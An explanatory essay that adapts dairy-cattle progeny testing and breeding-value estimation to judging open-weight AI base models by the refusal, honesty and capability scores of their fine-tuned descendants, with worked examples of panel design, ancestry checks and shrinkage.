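# Judging a base model by the behavior of its fine-tuned descendants

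## Progeny testing in livestock and its counterpart for AI models

Animal breeders use progeny testing to judge a parent by measuring its offspring. The standard case is the dairy bull, which carries genes that affect milk yield but gives no milk, so breeders can see what he passes on only in his daughters' records. An evaluator can test an AI model in much the same way if its developer has released it for others to modify. The evaluator trains the model further in many different ways, scores the behavior of each resulting model, and judges the original by the distribution of those scores instead of by its own score alone. People who download such a model often run a modified version, and they may learn little about that version from a test of the original.

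### When breeders test the offspring

An animal's own record costs less than its offspring's records and is available years earlier, so breeders use a progeny test only when the animal's own record is missing or uninformative. The clearest example is a trait that only one sex shows, and Weigel et al. (2017), in a review of a century of dairy breeding, note that this describes virtually every trait of interest in dairy cattle. With meat traits, the problem is that a breeder can examine the carcass only after the animal is dead.

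Progeny testing is also useful for traits with low heritability. Heritability is the share of the variation among animals that comes from genes they can pass on, rather than from feed, weather, illness and luck. For Norwegian Red cattle, *Simultaneous fitting of genomic-BLUP and Bayes-C components in a genomic prediction model* gives a heritability of 0.277 for milk yield and 0.136 for somatic cell count, the number of cells in the milk, which rises when a cow has an udder infection. At 0.136, a single cow's count mostly reflects her circumstances, so estimating what a sire passes on requires averaging over many daughters.

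Breeders deliberately selected animals well before they had any theory of inheritance, and *Advancements in Animal Breeding* credits Robert Bakewell (1726–1795) with setting the pattern. Numerical comparison of bulls came much later. According to Weigel et al., it began in the United States around 1915, when local bull associations compared the yields of a bull's daughters with those of the daughters' mothers, for a handful of bulls with a few daughters each. The U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) started leasing young bulls to farmers in 1918 to build up groups of daughters. It leased 1,200 bulls over the following forty years and calculated the first national evaluations of sires in 1936.

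These early comparisons had two faults that an evaluator of AI models could easily repeat. A mother's record came from an earlier year than her daughter's, when the weather and perhaps the management were different. And a bull with only two or three daughters could rank at the top or bottom of the list by luck. Breeders dealt with the first fault in the 1950s by comparing each daughter with other cows in the same herd at the same time. They dealt with the second through shrinkage, which moves estimates toward the average, especially for small families. Artificial insemination, which became available in the late 1930s, made much larger families possible because one bull could have daughters in many herds at once. *Single nucleotide polymorphism and haplotype effects associated with somatic cell score* covers 2,402 German Holstein bulls with an average of 937 daughters each. No one has nearly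 that many fine-tuned versions of one AI model under controlled conditions.

### What a breeding value is

In *Breeding Values*, Doolittle (1987) defines an animal's breeding value as twice the average value of its potential offspring, measured as a deviation from the population mean. The deviation is doubled because offspring get only half their genes from the animal and so show only half of its advantage.

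Farmers often work with half the breeding value, which meat breeders call the expected progeny difference and dairy breeders call transmitting ability. Getz, in *Genetic Improvement and Crossbreeding in Meat Goats*, gives the example of a buck with a progeny difference of +3 pounds for weaning weight. His kids should average three pounds heavier at weaning than the kids of all the other bucks and does in use, and his breeding value is +6 pounds. Getz notes that the farmer must mate the buck to a cross-section of does and not just to those with the most milk, because a buck mated only to the best does will look better than he is.

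Both figures are relative to a particular population. The average of many offspring settles toward a stable value, but breeders measure it from the mean of one population, so the course notes *Genetic Evaluations* limit comparisons of breeding values to animals within the same population. A bull rated +500 kilograms of milk in one country may not be better than a bull rated +400 in another.

### The AI terms

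A language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called its weights. Developers of open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, publish these numbers so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the models and train them further.

Developers train such a model in stages. During pretraining, they adjust its weights until it predicts the next piece of text well across a very large body of writing. The resulting raw pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Next, in instruction training, developers use examples of requests and good replies to get the model to respond to what a user asks. Safety training, which often overlaps with instruction training, uses further examples or rewards to make the model decline harmful requests.

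Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specialized dataset, such as a law firm's contracts or a company's customer chats. The original model is the parent, and the resulting model is a fine-tune, or descendant. A parent's family is all of its fine-tunes under study. The fine-tuning recipe is the data, algorithm and settings, which together with the parent and the seed determine the fine-tune. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the training examples. Researchers already describe models in family terms. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) linked fine-tunes to their parents to draw family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models.

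A milk record is a weight in kilograms. The records for a fine-tune are test scores of several kinds, and each needs some care in reading:

- The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. An evaluator might submit two hundred requests of the type "give me the steps for making a nerve agent" and count the replies that withhold the steps. A model that declined every request whatsoever would score 100%, so evaluators need a second count, of harmless questions that the model also declines.
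- An honesty score measures whether a model keeps to its own answer when something in the prompt favors a different one. The evaluator might ask in what year a certain bridge opened, and then ask again after adding that a tour company has already printed another year in its brochure and hopes to have it confirmed. A switch to the brochure's year counts against the model. A model can be wrong about the bridge and still pass.
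- A capability score measures how many tasks a model completes correctly, for example the percentage of right answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, where guessing alone earns about 25%.

### Matching the parts

The parent model takes the place of the bull, and each fine-tune the place of a daughter. The other parts line up less neatly.

| Dairy breeding | AI models |
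|---|---|
| Bull | Parent model |
| Cow he is mated to | Training data in the fine-tuning recipe |
| Herd, feed and season | Algorithm and settings in the fine-tuning recipe |
| Chance in which genes a calf receives | Seed |
| Daughter | Fine-tune |
| Milk record | Refusal, honesty or capability score |
| Herdmates by other bulls | Fine-tunes that the same recipe produced from other parents |
| Expected progeny difference | Parent effect |

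The fine-tuning recipe fills two rows because it corresponds to both the cow and the farm. Its data can introduce a trait that the parent model never had, as a cow can pass on a trait that the bull lacks. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through three lineages of ten generations, with each new model acquiring it by training. The trait appeared in 100 of 180 completions at the first generation and 38 of 180 at the tenth, but in none of 300 from the original model. The recipe's settings, such as the length of the training run, are more like feed and weather because they change how strongly the data influence the model without adding any content of their own.

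A dairy breeder can separate a bull's influence from the farm's because the farm also keeps daughters of other bulls. With AI models, this separation fails when different base models are fine-tuned by different methods, as if each bull had daughters in only one herd. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, tried to divide the differences in score among model, training method and seed. It used only full fine-tuning for its three small models, all from the GPT-2 family, and only QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the weights and training a small add-on, for its three larger generative models. The paper acknowledges that it cannot tell the effect of the method from the effect of the group of models, and it calls for a crossed design, in which each model is trained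 with each method.

The remedy is to apply a fixed set of fine-tuning recipes, called a panel, to every parent under comparison. The parent effect is then the expected difference between the scores of a parent's fine-tunes and the average over that panel. Like a breeding value, it is defined only relative to its reference group. A parent effect of +5 points on a panel of medical and legal recipes may not hold on a panel of role-play recipes. Parents and recipes may also interact, so that a particular parent does much better or worse with a particular recipe than their averages would predict.

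Breeders have had to decide where to keep a bull's daughters, and evaluators of base models have a similar choice. Most countries recorded daughters on ordinary farms. According to *Development of genetic evaluation for milk production traits of Holsteins in Japan*, Japan had no milk-recording program on its farms when it began testing 180 young Holstein bulls in 1969, so the government kept their daughters at its own stations. The stations were expensive and had limited room. Making every fine-tune on a panel is like testing at a station. Gathering fine-tunes that the public has already made is like recording on farms, since it gives the evaluator far more models but much less control over how they were trained.

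### Where the analogy breaks

A calf receives a random half of its father's genes and the rest from its mother, so a bull's breeding value is defined as twice his offspring's difference from the average. If his daughters give 300 kilograms more milk than average, his breeding value is +600. A fine-tune starts from all of its parent's weights, so the parent effect for an AI model is not doubled. If a model's fine-tunes refuse 5 percentage points more harmful requests than average, its parent effect is +5.

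A fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights but does not necessarily keep all of its parent's behavior. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only to a limited degree, so a tester can recognize a descendant because its responses match the parent's more closely than those of unrelated control models do. This supports the idea that fine-tunes inherit much from their parents, but the test measures resemblance across responses in general. Refusals are a small part of a model's behavior, and a fine-tune could lose most of them and still resemble its parent closely enough for the test to identify it.

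Chance also plays a different role in fine-tuning. Full sisters in a herd differ partly because each inherits a different random sample of her parents' genes, which no breeder can choose. Two fine-tunes made with the same recipe start as identical copies and diverge only through the random seed, which an evaluator can set, record and reuse. The size of the differences between sisters in cattle therefore shouldn't be used to predict the size of the differences between fine-tunes.

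Breeders test offspring partly because some traits can be measured only on a carcass, and partly because a single animal's own record is noisy. Measuring a model does not destroy it, and an evaluator can largely remove the noise by putting thousands of questions to the parent itself. The remaining reason to test a model's descendants is that the parent's own score, however precise, may describe something that fine-tuning changes. If fine-tuning never changed how the parents ranked, anyone who needed only a ranking could use the parents' own scores and avoid the expense of a progeny test.

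The vocabulary of inheritance needs similar care. *Machine Zygote* (2026) describes artificial agents that do have two parents. The experiment crossed four sires with four dams in every combination and tested 40 offspring of each pair. Sire and dam each had a significant effect on five of six traits, including speed and turning bias. For those five, the modeled share of variation due to parentage ranged from about 0.36 to 0.53. The paper does not call this share heritability, in part because the sires and dams were a fixed set not drawn from a breeding population. The same objection applies to any comparison of a few hand-picked AI models.

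### Two kinds of parent

Developers often release a model in two versions, one raw and one instruction-trained, and people fine-tune both. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) collected models whose Hugging Face pages name the model they came from, including 11 derived from Qwen3-0.6B and 7 from Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The collection labels both parents "Base", although only the second is a raw pretrained model. Hugging Face's "base model" field lists a fine-tune's starting point, whether or not it is raw, but many researchers use the phrase only for raw pretrained models. The terms "parent model" and "raw pretrained model" avoid this ambiguity.

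The case for a progeny test of refusal is almost as strong for a raw pretrained model as it is for the bull. The model has had no safety training, so its own refusal rate reveals little. Testing its fine-tuned descendants measures how reliably a given amount of safety training produces models that decline harmful requests, which matters to a company choosing a raw model on which to build an assistant. The panel has to include safety data, because otherwise hardly any descendant will refuse anything.

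An instruction-tuned parent already has a refusal rate, and its fine-tuned descendants show how well refusal survives training for purposes unrelated to safety, such as summarizing contracts. Most of the fine-tuning recipes in the panel are of this ordinary kind. This second measurement is more useful to anyone deciding whether to release a finished open-weight assistant.

Suppose the fine-tuned descendants of a raw model and those of an instruction-tuned model both refuse 60% of harmful requests on average. If the raw model refused almost none and the instruction-tuned model refused 95%, the rate rose by nearly 60 points in the first family and fell by 35 in the second. Ranking the two parents as equals because their families' averages match would repeat the error of comparing breeding values across populations. The two parents can also be related, since a developer's instruction-tuned release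 is itself a fine-tune of the raw model. The same release can therefore be a descendant in one progeny test and the parent in another.

### A borrowed name

As of October 2026, no published work appears to use the livestock breeders' terms "progeny test" or "breeding value" for judging an AI model by its fine-tunes. Researchers have borrowed many other ideas from biology. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) matches eleven ideas from population genetics with practices in AI development. For example, it pairs sexual reproduction with model merging, which combines several trained models into one. The eleven ideas do not include progeny testing or breeding value, which rate a single parent, whereas the paper is about what whole populations of models lose or keep over generations. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) compares the poor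 returns from merging closely related models to inbreeding depression, but acknowledges that genes and weights work differently.

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) predicts the benchmark scores of fine-tuned and merged models from their lineage, using 145 models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B. This resembles estimating a young bull's worth from his pedigree, whereas a progeny test evaluates a parent from its descendants. Simple averaging over a model's lineage predicted scores better on specialized science questions and complex reasoning, while a more elaborate method did better on instruction following. The paper suggests that the first two abilities pass more directly from parent to offspring. If so, a parent's effect on one kind of score is a poor guide to its effect on another.

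The other line of work concerns AI agents that rewrite their own code. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang and colleagues (2025) as scoring an agent's promise by combining the performance of all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. The score is meant to guide the choice of which agent should produce the next version, a decision very close to the breeder's. Unlike fine-tuned models, these descendants come from edits to an agent's code, not from further training of a model's weights.

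*Beneath the Surface* (2026) offers some evidence that a score based on an agent's offspring can disagree with the agent's own performance. It ran the same process on four pools of four parent agents to generate offspring. In every pool, the agent with the highest test score was not the one whose offspring improved the most on average. However, the sample was only sixteen parents, and improvement was measured against the parent's own score. Strong parents therefore had less room for improvement, and parents with lucky test results would tend to show less of it. Dairy breeders instead compare how much milk each parent's daughters produce.

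## Choosing which fine-tunes to measure

An evaluator can download fine-tunes that other people have made from a parent, or make new ones by running every parent through a panel of fine-tuning procedures. Downloading is far cheaper and shows what people do with the parent, but the evaluator can't control how the models were trained. The results also apply to different groups of future fine-tunes, so the two methods can rank the same two parents differently without either being wrong.

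### What public families look like

The family trees that Laufer and colleagues drew from Hugging Face vary widely in size and shape. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct children were quantized copies, which store the same weights with less precision to save memory. The other five were fine-tunes, and two of them produced all the later generations. Because the tree contains many near-duplicates and many models that owe part of their behavior to one of those two fine-tunes, it provides much less evidence about Granite than 146 separate fine-tunes would.

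Laufer and colleagues also found that models in the same family were more alike than models picked at random, and that two fine-tunes of the same parent were more alike than either was to the parent. Random drift from the parent would produce the opposite pattern, so they concluded that fine-tunes tend to change in the same direction. For example, licenses tend to change from restrictive to permissive, and models from multilingual to English-only.

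These similarities are between descriptions of models. The researchers compared the words in each model's metadata, such as its license, language and task tags, and repeated the analysis on model cards, the documentation pages that accompany models. They ran no prompts through the models, so the finding that siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent is not evidence that siblings refuse or answer alike. Some of the resemblance may come from the software people use to upload models, since about 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

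### From 2,688 models to eleven

Learning how fine-tunes behave requires choosing particular ones to test. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) selected and tested fine-tunes to try out a patch that restores lost safety behavior, and they recorded how they made the selection.

The candidates were text-generation models of one to two billion weights released since September 2024, ranked by the number of fine-tunes that Hugging Face listed on January 7, 2026. The four models kept were Meta's Llama-3.2-1B with 845 fine-tunes, a small DeepSeek model with 608, Google's Gemma 3 1B with 362 and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B-Base with 234. The fifth model had only 55, and the seventh had 6.

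Next they collected every model tagged as a fine-tune or adapter of those four parents. (An adapter is a small add-on trained without changing the parent's weights.) Tags could name either the raw parent or its instruction-trained version, and this gave 2,688 models. A keyword search for terms about fine-tuning and safety cut the number to 1,298. A language model then read each remaining model card and answered four yes-or-no questions: whether it documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety intentions or measures. The answer was yes for 1,067 cards on the task, but for only 362 on the dataset and 147 on safety.

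Finally, Han and Takahashi read the best-documented model cards themselves and picked a few varied fine-tunes for each parent. They evaluated only the Llama and Qwen families, 14 models in all. Three are the developers' own releases, and the other 11 are public fine-tunes.

| Parent | Tagged models | After keyword filter | Yes to all four questions | Public fine-tunes evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
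| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 521 | 24 | 7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 388 | 26 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 549 | 159 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 324 | 230 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 2,688 | 1,298 | 65 | 11 |

Each fine-tune's scores were compared with those of the instruction-trained parent. In the Llama family, the safety score, which rises as a model complies with fewer harmful requests, was on average 4.9 points below the parent's. But this average includes the raw pretrained Llama, which is the parent's ancestor, not its descendant. Without it, the average gap is 3.1 points.

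Two of the seven Llama fine-tunes probably don't belong in the average either. Han and Takahashi also measured how far each model's weights in one layer were from those of the instruction-trained Llama. The raw model and two fine-tunes, one for content safety and one for coding, were each 18.3% away, while the other five fine-tunes were between 0.9% and 3.8% away. The most likely explanation is that the makers of those two started from the raw model, so the two never had the safety training that the comparison treats them as having lost. The average loss for the other five is 0.9 points. Most of the apparent damage from fine-tuning in this family therefore depends on counting those two as descendants of the instruction-trained Llama.

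The model cards were also a poor guide to how a fine-tune would behave. Two of the Llama models came from accounts belonging to the company Argilla, and both were trained to call software functions. One scored 4.9 points below the parent on resisting requests for help with cyberattacks, and the other scored 4.3 points above it.

The Qwen and Llama families differed most in how they handled harmless questions that sound dangerous. On average, the four Qwen fine-tunes scored 20.1 points worse than their parent at answering them, while the Llama group scored 2.6 points better. This could be a real difference between the parents, but the two groups have no training recipe in common. The Qwen four are a guardrail model (which checks text against a set of rules), a tool-use model, a coding model and a model trained on harmful data. With only four Qwen fine-tunes, and different training in each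 group, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from Qwen.

### Biases in downloaded families

Developers choose a base model that suits their purpose. One building a coding assistant will look for a model that already writes good code, and one building a role-play bot may look for a model that seldom refuses. The fine-tunes' scores therefore reflect how well the base model matched those purposes as well as what it contributed. Similarly, a buck mated only with the best does will seem better than he is if breeders judge him by his offspring.

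Popular parents also attract different kinds of users. Hugging Face counted 617 adapters and 845 fine-tunes for Llama-3.2-1B, but only 10 adapters and 234 fine-tunes for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. If adapters and full fine-tuning affect refusals differently, a comparison of the two families partly compares training methods. Unpopular parents are hard to study because they have few fine-tunes. The seventh model in the ranking had six, and a newly released parent has none.

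Filtering can make the sample even less representative. The keyword search kept 69% of the Qwen family, 42% of the Llama family and 29% of the DeepSeek family. Developers who document their work may also take more care over safety, in which case the filter would overstate the safety of some parent models more than others. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that their sample favors publicly documented models. Failed training runs are missing too, because people seldom upload a model that didn't work.

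Some people fine-tune a model specifically to stop it refusing. Han and Takahashi deliberately included such models, and in their supplementary set built on Qwen3.5-27B, three of the four descendants were made to remove or reduce refusals. An average refusal rate for that family would mostly reflect how many such models the researchers chose to include, so an evaluator should report them separately from ordinary fine-tunes.

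### Missing and mistaken parents

A family's membership usually comes from the "base model" field that uploaders fill in. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe the field as optional and unverified, and cite an earlier survey in which more than 60% of models on Hugging Face recorded no parent. Errors can be honest mistakes. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) note that an uploader may leave the field blank or fill it in wrongly, and that a third party may re-upload someone else's model under a new name.

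Configuration files can also name a parent, but *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that people often fill in the files by hand, or software exports them with references that match no public model. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program listed every model name in the text of each model card, after the benchmark's makers had removed the structured header. The lists included the recorded parent for only 54.3% of 2,055 derived models.

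Merged models pose a different problem because they have several parents. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their resemblance analysis, partly because a family with merges is no longer a simple tree. Bin Adil and Aamir show that the proportions of a merge can sometimes be recovered. For a model whose maker had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, their method gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But a parent that supplied 36% of the weights does not necessarily account for 36% of the merged model's refusals. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of one parent should exclude merges.

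### Checking ancestry

Fine-tuning usually leaves a descendant's weights close to its parent's, while models trained separately from scratch have unrelated weights even when their designs are identical. Bin Adil and Aamir use this in a free tool that reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a model whose full download would be about 15 gigabytes. The tool compares the sample with stored samples from 37 well-known parents and reports a probability of descent. It identifies a model as a descendant only when that probability is 0.90 or above.

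They tested it on models whose parents the publishing organizations had documented, giving it eight candidate parents for each model. It picked the right parent for all 13 models scored. It also made no false match in 107 pairs of unrelated models, where the highest probability was 0.66. The test is small, and it left out wrong parents from the same family, such as a later version of the true parent, because they share ancestry. Confusing a parent with such a close relative is the mistake that matters most in a progeny test. The misplaced Llama fine-tunes in the census, for example, were assigned to the right family but probably to the wrong release.

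Someone can hide a model's origin from a direct comparison of weights by shuffling its internal units in a way that leaves its behavior unchanged. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) still works after such shuffling. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to a running signal. The method multiplies together the weight matrices at a block's entrance and exit, which cancels out any shuffling between them. It then subtracts a pattern that all trained models share and compares what is left, which depends on each model's history. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

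They tried this on Llama 2 7B with three documented descendants and seven models of the same design that other groups trained from scratch. Meta's chat version and the fine-tune Vicuna scored above 0.99. Code Llama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored 0.336. None of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. The score is the same whichever model comes first, so it shows that two models share an ancestor but not which one is the parent.

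It is harder to tell which of two related models is the parent. Weights tend to grow larger during training, so Yu and Wang (2025), in *Neural Phylogeny*, predicted that the model with smaller weights was the parent. This was right for 88.57% of Llama 2 pairs but only 58.01% of Llama 3 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The upload date is a simpler clue, which Hugging Face has recorded since March 2022, but re-uploaded models will have misleading dates.

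When the weights are unavailable, Ogawa and colleagues use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later descendants keep much of that increase. A model that fits the examples from tasks A and B probably descends from one that fits only A. On 25 small family trees they had built, the method named the right parent 74% of the time when given the actual training examples. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. The method also needs the complete family, its original ancestor and a list of every task used in training. An evaluator rarely has all of this for a family on Hugging Face.

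A sensible check for a downloaded family is therefore to compare each model's weights with those of every official release of the supposed parent, both raw and instruction-trained, and assign the model to the nearest release. This would have flagged the two doubtful Llama models. A fine-tune that is far from every release should be dropped or reported separately.

### Building a panel

Checking ancestry can correct the list of a base model's public fine-tunes, but it cannot make the recipes used on two base models comparable. That requires putting every base model through the same panel of fine-tuning recipes. No standard panel exists for this purpose, so the protocol below is a proposal.

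1. **Fix the parents.** Record the exact files of each release and whether it is raw or instruction-trained, and run separate panels for the two kinds. Score every parent before any training.
2. **Describe the users.** Write down which future fine-tunes the result should describe, and roughly what share of them each type makes up. A company that hosts models for businesses might expect mostly customer service, document summaries and coding.
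3. **Choose harmless tasks.** Pick perhaps eight datasets that cover those uses, and do so before seeing any scores. Otherwise it is easy to drop the dataset on which a favored parent does badly.
4. **Add data that conflicts with safety training.** Use perhaps four datasets that a well-meaning customer might supply, such as service transcripts in which the agent never turns anyone down, or role-play in which the character never breaks off. Put recipes meant to remove safeguards in a separate panel. If the parents are raw, add the same safety examples to every recipe.
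5. **Use several algorithms.** Train on every dataset with full fine-tuning, with an adapter, and with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Give each parent every combination.
6. **Choose settings by a rule.** A learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may suit one parent and wreck another. Try the same few rates on each parent and keep the one that performs best on the task itself. Don't look at refusal scores when choosing.
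7. **Repeat with several seeds.** Use the same list of seeds for every parent. The best division of effort between recipes and seeds depends on how much each of them changes the scores.
8. **Keep the failures.** Check every fine-tune for garbled output and report how often it occurs, but don't quietly remove the bad ones. A parent that often breaks under ordinary fine-tuning is a worse parent.
9. **Score everything in the same way.** Give every parent and fine-tune the same prompts, system prompt, sampling settings and judge, and publish the scores for each recipe as well as the averages.

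Twelve datasets, three algorithms and two seeds require 72 fine-tunes per parent, or 216 for three parents, plus the trial runs for the learning rate. That is affordable for models of one or two billion weights and expensive for very large ones. An evaluator with less money should cut algorithms or seeds before giving up on using the same recipes for every parent, because a panel that differs between parents has the same main fault as a family of downloaded fine-tunes.

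The last step needs the most care, because changing the judge can change the result by more than the difference between the parents. Evaluators commonly use another language model as the judge, to decide whether each reply was a refusal. Han and Takahashi used three such judges and took the majority verdict. All three agreed on only about 22% of the patched models' replies. Using one judge instead of the majority could erase or reverse the patch's apparent effect on safety in the small families. When they counted a reply as safe if any one judge thought so, the measured improvement in the Llama group rose from 8.5 points to 26.6. An evaluator who takes one parent's scores from a published table and measures the other's with a different judge may mostly be measuring the difference between the judges.

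The system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's message, matters for a similar reason. Han and Takahashi gave all their models one that told them to refuse unsafe requests. This treats the models equally, but it may hide a fine-tune's weakened refusals, since the instruction itself causes some of the refusals. They acknowledge that their results do not estimate how the models would behave in their usual setup. A panel could score every fine-tune with and without such a prompt, which adds test runs but no training.

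Sampling settings control how random a model's choice of words is. If they differ between families, one family may look less consistent only because its replies were more random. Using the same settings for all models is enough to prevent this.

### Which future fine-tunes each source represents

Downloaded descendants include only the fine-tunes that people chose to upload and labeled well enough for others to find. They are a reasonable guide to the next year's uploads from the same parent if its users stay much the same, but a poor guide to the fine-tunes that companies keep private, which may well outnumber the public ones and be made more carefully. They provide no information about a parent released last week.

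A panel represents the population that the evaluator wrote down in the second step. It can cover a parent on the day of release, and it can include private uses if the evaluator knows what they are. But the evaluator may be wrong about how people will use the parent. For example, twelve datasets of polite business text would give a misleading forecast for a parent that turns out to be popular for role-play.

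The two sources work best together. A census of public descendants can show which tasks and methods are common, and the evaluator can weight the panel's recipes to match. The weights matter when a parent's advantage depends on the recipe. Suppose parent A's fine-tunes refuse harmful requests at a rate 2 percentage points above the panel average after harmless training and 5 points below it after training that conflicts with safety, while parent B's do the reverse. If 90% of future fine-tunes use harmless data and the rest use data that conflicts with safety, A's refusal rate will be 1.3 points above average overall and B's 1.3 points below. If only half use harmless data, A's will be 1.5 points below and B's 1.5 points above.

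## Estimating a parent's effect from the scores of its fine-tunes

The simplest estimate of a parent's effect is the average score of its fine-tunes minus the average for all the parents under comparison. This treats a parent with four fine-tunes the same as one with forty, although chance affects an average of four scores much more. Cattle breeders solved the same problem when judging bulls from their offspring, and their solution needs only a few changes to work for AI models.

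### The result for dairy bulls

Take a bull with *n* daughters, each from a different and unrelated cow, so that the daughters are half-sisters who share only their father. Each has one milk record, which breeders have already adjusted for herd and season. Breeders measure how far to trust the resulting estimate by its reliability, the squared correlation between estimated and true breeding values across many bulls. A reliability of 0 means the estimates are worthless, and 1 means they are exact. The course notes *Genetic Evaluations* derive this formula, in which *h*² is the heritability of the trait:

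reliability = *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* = (4 − *h*²) / *h*²

The constant *k* is the variance among daughters of the same bull divided by the variance due to differences between bulls, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the total variance of the milk records is set to 1, genes that animals can pass on account for *h*² of it. A daughter gets only half of her father's advantage, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so differences between fathers account for *h*²/4. The remaining 1 − *h*²/4 is variation among daughters of the same bull, which comes from their mothers, their feed and the chance in which genes they received. So *k* = (1 − *h*²/4)/(*h*²/4). Averaging *n* daughters divides the variance within the family by *n* but doesn't change the variance due to fathers, so the father's share of the variance in family averages is *n*/(*n* + *k*).

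With a heritability of 0.25, *k* is 15, so five daughters give a reliability of 0.25, fifteen give 0.5 and sixty give 0.8. An animal's own single record has a reliability equal to the heritability, also 0.25. For a trait the animal shows itself, such as growth, a breeder therefore learns as much from five offspring as from the animal's own record, and more from six. In *Deregressing estimated breeding values and weighting information for genomic regression analyses*, Garrick, Taylor and Fernando (2009) found the same balance when they calculated how much weight each kind of record deserves in a combined analysis. At this heritability, the average of five half-sib offspring got the same weight as one record on the animal, and the average of ten got 1.6 to 1.9 times as much.

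The break-even number changes little with heritability, from between four and five at 0.1 to seven at 0.5, but the number of offspring needed for a precise estimate changes a lot. Squaring the accuracies in Van der Werf's *Principles of Estimation of Breeding Values* gives reliabilities for twenty offspring of 0.34 at a heritability of 0.1 and 0.62 at 0.3.

### Splitting one fine-tune's score into parts

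For AI models, the evaluator can write the score of any fine-tune on a panel as a sum:

score = mean + parent + recipe + interaction + seed + measurement error

As an illustration, imagine a fine-tune that refused 63% of harmful requests in a test. In reality nobody can see the separate parts, but they might be these:

- **Mean, 70.** This is the average refusal rate over every parent and every recipe.
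- **Parent, +4.** Fine-tunes of this parent refuse 4 points more than average across the recipes. This is the parent effect.
- **Recipe, −9.** The recipe trains the model on role-play, which lowers refusal by 9 points for the average parent.
- **Interaction, −3.** Role-play costs this particular parent 3 points more than it costs the average parent.
- **Seed, +2.** The random order of the training examples happened to suit this run.
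- **Measurement error, −1.** The test used a limited number of prompts, and the count came out one point below the rate that endless testing would have shown.

The evaluator can't recover six numbers from a single score of 63, but with many fine-tunes they can estimate how much each part varies, which is enough to estimate a parent's effect. If the parts are independent, their variances add, and the formula for bulls applies with *k* equal to the variance within families divided by the variance between parents. The estimated parent effect is the family's deviation from the average multiplied by *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of fine-tunes in the family. The formula for bulls also multiplies by 2 because breeding value is defined as twice the parent's effect on its offspring.

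### Why recipe effects cancel

When every parent is fine-tuned with the same panel of recipes, each family's average score includes the same average recipe effect, so subtracting one family's average from another's removes it, however large it is. If the evaluator instead gave one parent only a contract-summarizing recipe worth +2 points and another only the role-play recipe worth −9, the first parent would look 11 points better even if the two were equally good.

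Cattle breeders correct for herd averages in the same way. In Van der Werf's example, a bull called Bert weighs 330 kilograms in a herd that averages 300, and John weighs 300 in a herd that averages 260. John is 40 above his herd's average and Bert only 30 above his, so with a heritability of 0.30 John's estimated breeding value is +12 and Bert's is +9, although Bert is heavier. Van der Werf adds that the correction would be unfair to Bert if his herd's average was high because the farmer had used better bulls. An evaluator runs the same risk when correcting for recipes in a collection of downloaded fine-tunes. If people mostly use a certain recipe on the best parents, its average score is high partly because of those parents, and subtracting that average removes part of their effect. A full panel avoids this problem because every recipe is applied to the same parents.

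Interactions don't cancel, because each one belongs to a single pairing of parent and recipe. Whether to count them as error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the panel covers every use that matters, a parent's average interaction over those recipes is a real advantage or disadvantage and belongs in the parent effect. More often the panel is a sample meant to represent a wider range of future uses. The chosen recipes may then happen to favor a parent, so the interactions are part of the noise. The examples below take this second view and use invented variances, in round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

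### Shrinkage: four fine-tunes against sixteen

Two parents, Oak and Pine, were fine-tuned with recipes drawn from the same population, and the evaluator has removed the recipe effects from the scores. Oak has 4 fine-tunes, which average 10 points above the mean of all parents. Pine has 16, which average 8 points above it. The variance between parents is 16 and the variance within families is 64, so *k* is 4.

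| | Fine-tunes | Average above the mean | Weight, *n*/(*n* + 4) | Estimated parent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 4 | +10 | 0.5 | +5 |
| Pine | 16 | +8 | 0.8 | +6.4 |

Oak has the higher average but the lower estimate because it has fewer fine-tunes, so luck affects its average more. The variance between parents is 16, a standard deviation of 4 points, so fewer than one parent in a hundred has a true effect of +10 or more. The variance due to luck in the average of Oak's four fine-tunes is 64/4, also 16, so the best estimate of Oak's effect is half of its 10 points, or 5. For Pine's 16 fine-tunes, the variance due to luck is only 64/16, or 4, so the best estimate is four fifths of its 8 points, or 6.4.

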